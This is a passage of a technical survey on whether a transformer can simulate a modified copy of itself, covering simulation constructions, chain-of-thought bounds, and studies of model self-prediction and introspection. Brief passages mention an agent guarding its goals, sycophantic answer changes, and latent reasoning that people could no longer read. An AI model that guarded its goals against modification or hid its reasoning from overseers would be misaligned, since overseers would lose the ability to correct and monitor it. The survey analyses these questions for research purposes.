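The proof compares the number of products the simulator must match with the number of values it can adjust. In the example above, each of the four products must be right, because attention may mix the text differently along each route, so errors on different routes cannot cancel. In general there are H^L products. A simulator of width m can adjust them only through its embedding and output matrix, which together amount to an m × m grid of numbers. Each product is a weighted sum of the numbers in that grid, with weights that do not depend on the target. If the grid has fewer than H^L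 numbers, at least one target has products that no choice of numbers can give, so m² must be at least H^L.

The bound applies only to simulators that reproduce the target's attention scores, layer by layer and head by head. TinT avoids the bound by using several of its own layers to simulate each layer of the inner model, and its size grows roughly in proportion to the inner model's. Nobody has proved a similar bound for every simulator of the same depth, and Liu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

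#### What the description contains

The embedding holds products of weights from different layers, which must be calculated before the universal transformer runs. Like the formulas for merging the layers of a small network, this moves work from the forward pass to the preparation, and a large network would need far too many products.

Most transformers also have MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to one common type, in which units multiply two sums together, if the blocks have no constant terms. They also cover residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The required width then grows as (2Hr)^L, where r is the number of units in an MLP block. For H = 12 heads, L = 12 layers and r = 3,072 units, (2Hr)^L has 59 digits.

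Normalization with learned settings is a harder obstacle. Suppose the target normalizes each list at the end of a layer and then adds a learned constant. An all-zero input stays all zeros after the embedding, whatever the embedding's entries are, so the universal transformer gives the same output for every target. But targets with different constants give different outputs, so the universal transformer must be wrong about at least one of them. Nearly all language models use some form of learned normalization, so the theorem does not cover them as they stand.

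Liu and colleagues prove that if the transformer is wide enough, random weights are universal with probability 1. A network could therefore be universal in this sense without being designed for it. With random weights, finding the embedding means solving a large set of linear equations, in which small rounding errors may grow. But an ordinary language model is far too narrow, and its embedding matrix is part of its trained weights. A user who types a prompt can only select rows from that matrix, not replace it.

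Learning a suitable embedding can also be difficult. The researchers fixed the inner weights of the network of width 1,024 and trained only the embedding and the output matrix. The task was to find a symbol's previous occurrence, take the symbol after it and repeat the lookup once. Accuracy was 33 per cent with the designed weights and 31 per cent with random ones, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. An ordinary attention-only transformer with all its weights trained reached only 52 per cent. Adding residual connections and normalization to the fixed networks raised accuracy to 100 per cent with the designed weights and 86 per cent with random ones, but the theorem excludes normalization. The researchers also trained the embeddings to solve a task, not to imitate another network, so the experiment shows only that a network with fixed inner weights can be useful.

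### Programs in the prompt

A third design keeps the transformer small and runs it many times. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that takes its own output as its next input. The input contains a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad for the current calculation. On each loop, the transformer copies the numbers it needs from the memory to the scratchpad, carries out one command and copies the result back.

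"Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers" describes a simple machine with only one kind of command, which subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the machine jumps to another command in the list; otherwise it continues with the next one. For example, if A holds 3 and B holds 5, the command changes B to 2 and the machine continues. If the command runs again, B becomes −1 and the machine jumps. With enough memory, a machine that repeats this kind of command can carry out any computer program, and a transformer with nine layers of two heads each can execute the command. A version with 13 layers has more powerful commands, such as multiplying two matrices, and can train a neural network by gradient descent.

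The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the program. In principle, one of these programs could therefore simulate the looped transformer itself with some of its weights changed, if the weights fit in memory. The simulation would need more loops instead of more layers. If every command did one arithmetic operation, running a copy of Gemma on one token would take more than 50 billion loops. Matrix commands would greatly reduce this number, but each loop of a simulated machine would still take several loops of the machine that runs it. If the number of loops per answer is fixed, the machine can't finish simulating a copy that uses all of them.

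Giannou and colleagues treat the input as a prompt, although it consists of lists of numbers rather than words. In 2025, Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues proved a related result that needs no loops. One attention layer with suitable weights can carry out many learning algorithms, including a step of gradient descent on a simple model. Hu and colleagues showed that a fixed network of two attention layers can reproduce any of these algorithms to any desired precision, if the prompt encodes the weights of the layer that carries it out. The prompt again consists of lists of numbers, which the designer may choose freely. Here too, the simulator is larger than its target, with two layers instead of one.

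### Many small runs in place of a large one

Yu and Alman (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, prove that a small transformer can simulate one that reads a longer text, N tokens instead of M, by working in pieces. An outside program sends pieces of the text to the small transformer, together with the weights to use, and arranges the results. If both transformers have the same number of layers and heads, the method takes on the order of (N/M)² calls to the small one.

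The square arises because attention compares every token with every other. If the text has 131,072 tokens, the length of Gemma's full context, and the small transformer can read 1,024, the text divides into 128 blocks, giving 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of blocks to compare. The total arithmetic hardly changes, since 16,384 comparisons of 1,024 × 1,024 tokens are the same as one of 131,072 × 131,072. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can do much better on every text. When each token attends only to a limited number of recent ones, as in most of Gemma's layers, about N/M calls are enough.

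The theorem shows that a limit on what a network can do in one run need not apply to a series of runs, provided that something carries the results from one run to the next. The method does not let a network with few weights run one with many in a single pass. Someone has to supply the large transformer's weights with each call, and the outside program has to store intermediate results between calls. The number of rounds of calls also has to grow in proportion to the number of layers, because later layers need the results of earlier ones.

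Yu and Alman also consider the reverse task, in which one long run replaces many short ones. A single-layer transformer that reads about N tokens can do the work of N/M small ones, each with its own text and its own weights. But each text has to be multiplied by its weights outside the transformer. Yu and Alman think this outside step is probably unavoidable, because the large transformer applies the same weights at every position. A network that tries to run a modified copy of itself at spare positions has the same difficulty. Its own weights apply there too, so any differences have to come in through the activations.

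### Copies of equal size and trained models

TinT shows that a network can run and train another network within a forward pass, if the inner model is several times smaller than the simulator and an approximate result is good enough. This matters for an argument about self-prediction only if a smaller network behaves enough like the larger one to stand in for it.

None of these designs runs a copy of its own size in one pass. That alone doesn't show it is impossible, because each design shows only what resources are enough, and a better design might need fewer. A lower bound by Liu and colleagues does rule it out for one method, which is to reproduce the copy's attention scores. An attention-only transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads needs a width of at least three million to run all others of its shape this way, so one with GPT-2's width of 768 cannot. For other methods, the main general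 obstacle is still the memory needed to describe an arbitrary copy.

All these designs also have extra overhead because they can run targets that have nothing in common with the simulator. A slightly modified copy shares almost all of its computation with the original. If the change is low-rank, a network could reuse its own weights for the copy and add only the effect of the change, which none of the designs above does. This would reduce the overhead but not remove it, because the network would still need extra steps to add that effect in each layer.

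No one knows whether trained models contain machinery of this kind. The main reason to suspect they do is in-context learning, a language model's ability to improve at a task after reading examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. One hypothesis is that the model does this by training a smaller model within its activations. Panigrahi and colleagues argue that TinT makes this hypothesis more plausible, because earlier designs needed enormous simulators for even tiny inner models. They see a safety problem if the hypothesis is true, because harmful text in a prompt could train the inner model without changing the deployed model's weights.

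"Trainable Transformer in Transformer" offers little evidence that real models work this way. It reports that TinT performs about as well as OPT-1.3B, a trained model of similar size. But the two have different strengths. When both were given 32 examples and no calibration, OPT-1.3B scored 90 per cent on one set of film reviews and TinT scored 74, while on telling subjective sentences from objective ones OPT-1.3B scored 74 and TinT scored 82. In-context learning may also have other explanations. For instance, a model may use the examples to recognize which task from its training data it is facing, which requires no inner training.

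Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives limited insight into existing models, and Giannou and colleagues say theirs has nothing in common with how developers train real models. Even if a language model did train a smaller model while processing a prompt, the smaller model would be learning the task in the prompt. It would not have to resemble the language model, so running it would not show the effect of a change to the language model's own weights.

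## Working through the simulation in a chain of thought

The limits on serial depth apply to a model that answers in a single pass. If the model may write first, its text can hold the steps of a simulation. Take the modified copy of the small network in which the weight of 0.5 becomes 1. Given the copy's six weights and the input (2, 1), a language model can write:

> A = 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. B = 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. Output = 3 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 7.

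Each token joins the input of the next pass, so by the time the model works out the output, it can read the 3 and the 1 from its own text. Within a pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. A written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so the next step can use all the layers again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of one pass of Gemma 3 27B at no more than 11,662 sequential steps, so a thousand written tokens raise the limit to almost 12 million. But a token carries at most 18 bits, and the lower layers of later passes get nothing else from the top layer.

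### What each length of chain adds

A chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of two symbols, a 1,000-token prompt would allow about ten written tokens, and only 1,024 chains have that length. A shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and pick the one the transformer would have written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* proved that logarithmic chains can solve only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta gives a tighter limit, TC0, which is the same as for a single pass.

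A chain about as long as the prompt is enough to keep a running result. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can then combine long lists of rearrangements of five objects, the kind of task on which He and colleagues' models failed without writing. Chains of polynomial length reach exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on length, a transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time.)

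In the proofs, each token the transformer writes represents one step of the machine. The token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for chains at least as long as the prompt, raising the length from r to even a slightly higher power of r makes new problems solvable. Part of the proof uses the fact that a computer can reproduce a chain of t tokens in at most about t³ steps, and a chain of t tokens can reproduce t steps of a computer. If chains of t and t⁹ tokens solved the same problems, computers with t³ and t⁹ steps would too, which the time hierarchy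 theorem rules out. Padding the prompt with blank symbols then extends the result from t⁹ to t raised to any power above 1.

Running a modified copy takes about two operations per weight for each token, which is polynomial time, so a long enough chain can do it. The bound on a single pass no longer rules out the simulation. The chain can also work without imitating a Turing machine. In a construction from *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer writes the intermediate values of a computation one after another, computing each from the tokens before it.

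Le and colleagues avoid the usual diagonal proof because they think it is conceptually unclear what it would mean for one transformer to read another's description and simulate it step by step. Turing machines offer an indirect way to make this idea definite. Some Turing machines can run any program from its description, including a program that runs a transformer, and a transformer with a chain of thought can imitate such a machine. However, the known general method takes on the order of t² machine steps to reproduce a chain of t tokens, so the original needs a much longer chain than the copy. If both chains have the same length limit, the original again falls short of simulating the copy, as it does within a single pass.

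#### Rounding and unlimited inputs

Most of these proofs assume that activations become more precise as the text grows, and that attention picks out its targets exactly. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids both assumptions. Its transformers use ordinary softmax attention and round their activations, but their number of layers and the length of their activation vectors must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Nearly all the activations are −1, 0 or 1, so a small block of units after each attention step can correct small errors by moving each value to the nearest of the three. Rounding to 16 bits, as most real models do, is then precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

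Researchers still disagree about whether a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate every Turing machine. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) claims that it cannot simulate some of them, including ones for arithmetic. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) cites a proof that it can simulate all of them, given enough context and enough text. The two results presumably rely on different definitions of a transformer. The disagreement concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it hardly matters for simulating a copy of known size that runs for a known number of steps.

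#### How short a chain could be

The theorems above show that chains of a certain length are enough, but they don't show that shorter chains would fail. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves lower bounds on chain length for four algorithmic problems, in transformers whose attention picks out particular positions. The bounds are all about N or N log N tokens for a prompt of length N. Proving much higher bounds would also prove that Turing machines need more than linear time for the same problems, and such proofs are extremely difficult even for problems widely expected to be hard.

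So no theorem implies that simulating a copy of Gemma takes billions of tokens. The number of tokens depends on how much of the simulation each forward pass does without writing out intermediate results.

### The price in tokens

Suppose Gemma 3 27B writes one token for each multiplication and the addition that follows it. Simulating the copy's forward pass on a single token then takes 27 billion written tokens, which would fill about 206,000 contexts of 131,072 tokens. Writing them at 100 tokens a second would take more than eight years. Each written token requires a forward pass, so the simulation uses about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 27 billion times as much as running the copy directly. The compute used to train Gemma would be enough to simulate the copy on about 1,560 tokens.

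Both the one token and the 100 tokens a second are round assumptions. The table keeps the speed fixed and varies the rest.

| What the model writes | Tokens | Full contexts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens per multiplication | 270 billion | 2.1 million | 86 years |
| One token per multiplication | 27 billion | 206,000 | 8.6 years |
| One token per weighted sum | 4.1 million | 31 | 11 hours |
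| One token per number passed between layers | 333,000 | 2.5 | 56 minutes |

The first row is closest to real longhand, since even "0.5 × 2 = 1" takes several tokens. The third row assumes that the model adds up thousands of products within a pass and writes only the total. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that this can work even with a single artificial neuron. By reading its own earlier outputs, the neuron can produce the result of every unit in a larger network, each at a set step, with zeros in between. But its weights contain the larger network's weights, so it can simulate only that network, not one described in its input.

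To write only the totals, Gemma would have to perform up to 21,504 multiplications correctly in one pass, using weights from the prompt. The last row requires computing most of a layer per pass, which takes hundreds of millions of multiplications. A pass has enough operations for this, but the results on three-step and four-step questions without written reasoning give little reason to expect a trained model to do it.

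The time also scales with speed, size and the length of the copy's text:

- At 1,000 tokens a second, 8.6 years becomes ten months.
- A copy with one billion weights takes 116 days at the original speed.
- A ten-token question takes ten times as long as a single token, or 86 years, because every position needs its own calculation.
- Training the copy on one token takes three times as long as running it, about 26 years. Training it on a million tokens takes 26 million years.

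Since the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, a thousand chains running side by side could finish the single pass in about three days. Something outside the model would have to divide up the work and collect the results.

Much faster writing may be possible. Tzamos (2026) claims in a company blog post, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, that a transformer built to act as a computer can run C programs for millions of steps in seconds. At a million steps a second, 27 billion steps would take seven and a half hours. But that transformer has a computer built into it, whereas an ordinary language model has only the weights it learned from text.

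### Weights and working memory

The prompt has to supply the copy's weights, however long the chain of thought, because the model cannot read its own weights. At one token per weight, the copy's weights would fill 206,000 context windows before the simulation began. A rule such as "halve every weight in the tenth layer" is short, but the model can't apply it step by step in a chain of thought without access to the original weights.

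Context length is a problem for the intermediate results too, although summaries can help. In the scheme that Brösamle and Eckstein analyse, a model writes a stretch of text, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. The context then needs to be only about as long as the memory the computation uses, however many steps it takes. A forward pass on one token needs to keep only some tens of thousands of numbers at a time, which would fit into Gemma's context. But their theorem counts the input as part of the memory, and here the input includes the copy's weights.

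An outside store could hold the weights and hand them over a few at a time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that if a program outside the model keeps the tape of a Turing machine, each step of the machine takes only a constant number of calls to the model. The context never has to hold more than two blocks of text at once. This solves the storage problem but leaves the number of steps almost unchanged. (A model with tools could also load an actual copy and run it, which is an experiment and no longer a simulation within itself.)

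### Mistakes along the way

A long calculation needs very reliable steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) begins with a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, so its chance of getting t steps right is pᵗ. That chance falls below half after 69 steps if the model is 99 per cent accurate per step, and after 693 steps if it is 99.9 per cent accurate. To have an even chance of completing 27 billion steps without a mistake, the model could make no more than about one mistake per 39 billion steps on average.

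The formula is too strict for a simulated network, because a small error in one product often leaves the final token unchanged. Gemma, for example, still works when its weights are rounded to 4 bits. Skipping a row of weights or putting a result in the wrong place would do far more damage.

Sinha and colleagues tested this kind of bookkeeping directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing anything else. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a more than even chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. Gemma 3 27B was among the models that did worse.

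Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in larger models. Models trained to reason in writing did not show this effect, and they could do many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four without written reasoning. These models date from 2025, so current ones may well do more.

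In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) used a harder procedure, MD5, which scrambles a text into a fixed-length code. A single wrong bit along the way almost always ruins the result. They had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, carry out the algorithm in 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier ones. Ordinary code did the arithmetic, but the model had to call the tools in order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next.

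Of 105 sessions with one provider, 34 produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. If errors were equally likely at every call, that would mean about one mistake in 400 calls. The overall success rate is hard to judge because the other 71 sessions include aborted development runs as well as cases where the model looped or stopped early. The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers into the wrong places for the next round. Several long runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds.

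In a second version, another instance of the model did the arithmetic, with a majority vote over three attempts. Most failures still came from the model that carried the numbers. This is a bad sign for longhand simulation, in which each multiplication is easy but billions of numbers have to end up in the right place.

#### Voting and training

Voting over repeated answers can make long runs reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system handled each move separately, collecting several answers from a language model and taking a vote. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so a longer task should need only a few more votes per step. Voting works less well when the model tends to repeat the same mistake, and a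 few moves took noticeably more rounds than the rest.

Simulating one pass of Gemma would take about 26,000 times as many steps as the puzzle. An outside program would also have to split the task into pieces and pass results between them. *LEAD* (2026) finds that reliability comes mainly from this splitting across different models and puzzles, and that shortening the context alone does not produce the same reliability.

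Another remedy is to train the model on the procedure itself. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to execute a small programming language, MicroPy, from records of running programs. It predicted every step correctly on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the language's source code and could write its own tools, but it matched the expected step in only 78 per cent of cases on one task and 75 per cent on another. Some of its failures may have been formatting errors rather than calculation errors, because it had to reproduce the record in the exact format.

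Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. A six-layer model learned the procedure well with summaries but performed badly without them when it trained on chains of up to about 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers solved the problem, whereas doubling the precision of the activations made almost no difference. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

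So a transformer can execute millions of steps correctly if it has been trained on the right procedure and the procedure needs little memory. It seems that such training could teach a transformer to simulate a small network step by step in its chain of thought. If the network were a copy of the model's own size, the amount of computation and the need to supply the copy's weights would still be problems.

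### Depth without written text

Looped transformers, such as the one by Giannou and colleagues, gain serial depth by repeating their layers instead of writing out intermediate steps, although a fixed number of loops still limits the depth for each token.

A recurrent network updates a set of numbers at each position and passes them to the next, so its depth grows with the length of the text even if the model writes nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate this depth as proportional to (layers + tokens) × log(width). The numbers it passes along have to hold everything the simulation needs from earlier positions, which leaves little room for the copy's weights.

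Continuous latent thoughts replace the written tokens of a chain with lists of activations. In *CoLT* (2026), the model feeds the list from its last layer back in as the next input. Each latent thought stands for several tokens of ordinary reasoning. A thousand latent thoughts provide as much depth as a thousand tokens, but each can carry far more information. In a model like Gemma, a list of 5,376 activations at 16 bits each holds about 86,000 bits, compared with 18 for a token.

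This could make the simulation much shorter. All the numbers that one layer of the copy passes to the next would fit into one latent thought, so 62 thoughts could replace the 333,000 tokens in the last row of the table. Each pass would still have to apply a whole layer of unfamiliar weights correctly. The model would also need access to those weights, which would still take up about five million lists. People could no longer check the simulation by reading it unless they found a way to translate the activations.

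The cache can also add depth. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only its own part of the cache, so the cache carries no information from later layers back to earlier ones. Some looped models save memory by sharing cache space between loops. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but has cache space for only five loops, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first stored. On the next token, the first loop then reads what the sixth loop stored for the previous token. Each token still gets only ten loops, but the chain of dependent steps grows by about five loops with every token, even if the tokens are meaningless filler.

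Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the number of layers, the width and the length of the text no longer bound a model's serial depth if the model can read activations from a memory that lasts between queries, process them and store the results. A large enough memory could also hold the weights of a copy, but something with access to those weights would have to put them there.

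## What a network has learned about its own behaviour

A language model can answer a question about its own behaviour in a single pass, without writing out a simulation, and researchers have measured how often such answers are right. The model could reach a correct answer by computing the reply it would give and then working out the property in question from that reply. It could also recall a self-model, which is a description of itself that training has stored in its weights.

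The small network can either compute a forecast of its own output or store one. In the version with a third input, setting that input to 1 makes the network compute its usual output, 4 for (2, 1), as a forecast. Another version could store the number 4 in an extra weight and output it whenever someone asks about (2, 1). Both forecasts are correct until someone changes the weight of 0.5 to 1, which raises the network's output to 7. The computed forecast also becomes 7, because its computation uses the changed weight, while the stored forecast stays at 4.

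### What each way costs

To work out a property of its own reply, a network needs the layers that normally compute the reply plus a few more, so the reply has to be available before the last layer. The calculation uses activations and needs no stored self-description. Training may make the reply available at an earlier layer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrow task, moves the feature that a model reports to earlier layers, where existing mechanisms can put it into words.

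A network's computed forecast of its own behaviour can be wrong because everything in the prompt affects it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Including the person's race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of answering "yes" by 3.85 on average. When the researchers asked the model what it would have decided without this information, its answers differed by 9.24 from those it gave when the information was actually missing.

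A stored description needs few layers but takes up space in the weights. A rate between 0 and 100 per cent takes about seven bits, so rates for a thousand kinds of situation take about 7,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the 432 billion bits in Gemma's weights. The description has to be a summary, because Gemma's vocabulary allows about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token prompts and a record of its reply to each one would not fit.

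As in the small network, we could test whether a network computes its forecasts or recalls them by changing its behaviour and checking whether the forecasts change too. This works only if the change leaves the network's stored description of its behaviour alone, and real training may alter both. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models fine-tuned to make risk-seeking choices can describe this tendency when asked, and later work found that a single vector (a list of numbers added to the activations) can capture the effect. If a model's forecast changes with its behaviour, the model may have computed the forecast, or it may have recalled a description that training updated along with the behaviour.

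### Models trained to predict themselves

Most later work responds to an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict, without written reasoning, properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, whether a number would be even, or whether a choice would favour wealth. They then ran each model on the prompt itself to see how it actually replied.

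Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

For comparison, they trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o should have done at least as well as Llama if the examples supplied all the useful information. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage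 in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

The trained models also predicted how likely their replies were. A model that names "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent should give "a" a 70 per cent chance of being the second letter. Llama's average error in these predictions fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour, whereas GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely replies, so Llama must have obtained the probabilities of other replies in another way.

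Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself keep up with changes in its behaviour. They took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. This changed its behaviour on other prompts too. Where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. This favours the view that the model computes its predictions rather than recalling a stored description of itself, though the training may also have updated such a description.

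The retrained GPT-4o is a modified copy of the earlier one, but it made these forecasts after the modification. Nobody asked the earlier GPT-4o what the copy would reply. If the earlier model had computed a reply internally, it would have used its own weights and arrived at its own reply, not the copy's.

The experiment's failures fit the idea that the models compute their replies. The models could not beat simple guessing on the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply, all of which depend on text that takes many passes to produce. A model also did not always predict itself better than another model did. When asked whether Llama would change an answer in response to hints or follow-up questions, Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. Binder and colleagues suggest internal simulation as a possible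 mechanism but did not test it directly.

### Stricter comparisons

A model's general sense of what a good reply looks like may match its own behaviour better than it matches another model's, even if the model has no special access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controls for this by comparing models with very similar ones. The study covers 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights.

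One study measured each model's preference between two sentences by the difference between the probabilities it gave them, and by its answer when asked which was better English. If models have special access to themselves, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's, but they did not. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. It depended on how similar two models were, with no extra advantage when they were the same. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

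Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they trained models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity. Song and colleagues also accept that larger closed models might do better. The two sets of results are compatible, since Binder and colleagues' models did little better than simple guessing until they were specially trained. Such training may teach a model to use information that it would not otherwise use.

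*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection in a model as obtaining information about its own internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The paper responds to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which required only that the internal state cause an accurate report. Under that looser definition, a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever is introspecting.

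The researchers asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance. This is weak evidence about self-prediction, however, because the software applies the temperature after the last layer. Unless the prompt mentions the setting, a network can learn about it only from the text it has already produced, which an outsider can read too.

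A model may also seem to predict its own behaviour while using only the information in the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the models. The researchers also trained the labelling method on randomly shuffled data, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

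The paper accepts that Binder and colleagues controlled for this, because their second model had the same question and similar training data. It still objects that a model can simulate its own forward pass without representing the states *as its own*, which the paper requires for introspection in the strong sense. Forecasting behaviour doesn't require this, because a simulation that yields the right reply is useful whether or not the model represents it as a fact about itself.

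### Later words and later conclusions

Naphade and colleagues tested models without special training on tasks that required predicting further ahead. In one, a model had to name the K-th word of its reply, with K between 1 and 10. Scores ranged from 38.2 per cent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o did not beat simple guessing on its third word even after Binder and colleagues had trained it, though the two studies used different prompts and baselines. A model can get a later word right without computing the earlier ones if its replies often begin in a standard way.

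In another task, models forecast what they would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing. The researchers ran the reasoning ten times to see how often the model chose each option, then asked ten times for a forecast without reasoning. They also recorded the model's immediate decision. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate decisions were.

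Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has latent access to its long-term behaviour. A simpler explanation is that its forecasts were less certain than its immediate decisions. Their measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes overconfidence heavily. If reasoning leads to each option half the time, an immediate decision with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent scores 0.51, where 0 is perfect, while a forecast of 70 and 30 per cent scores 0.09. A model that became less certain about every dilemma could therefore improve its score even if it had no information about where its reasoning would lead.

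Their analysis of Qwen3-32B is consistent with either explanation. The forecasting prompt and the ordinary prompt led to different preferences only from layer 60 onwards, near the end of the network. In that layer, the forecasting prompt spread attention over more of the text. Applying this attention pattern to the run with the ordinary prompt reproduced 23.9 per cent of the shift in preference. Written reasoning takes hundreds of passes, so the last few layers did not carry it out step by step.

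Across all tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise by chance 2.1 per cent of the time. But the comparison did not include near-twins, so the same objection about similarity applies.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Afterwards, the model could often name those words when asked what its first or second word would be, although its training contained no such questions. This result supports a modest explanation of how the model predicts its own behaviour. Each question about its reply includes the original prompt, so the association that produces the word can also produce the prediction.

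### What a model was about to write

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's activations directly, which gives a cleaner test than retraining. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. They did so before the concept had affected their written output, so they could not have inferred it from their own text.

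In another experiment, which bears more directly on self-prediction, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model answered that it was an accident. But when he also added the activations for "bread" at positions before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have checked the word against activations from before the reply, which hold the kind of information about what it was going to write that a computed forecast needs.

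*Can LLMs Introspect?* disputes part of this. In its tests, four open models often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept, even though their instructions distinguished the two cases. So the models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting that their activations had changed. The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey used. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says its mechanism may be shallow. Also, a network that can notice a change after it happens may not be able to predict what a proposed change would do.

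### Tendencies across situations

An agent guarding its goals would need to know how it tends to behave over many situations, not how one reply begins. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know this about themselves, using 12 model configurations and nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user disagreed, and the model had to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and real rates would mean that they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that they have no such relation.

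| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about capable AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about capable AI agents in general, given the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
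| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

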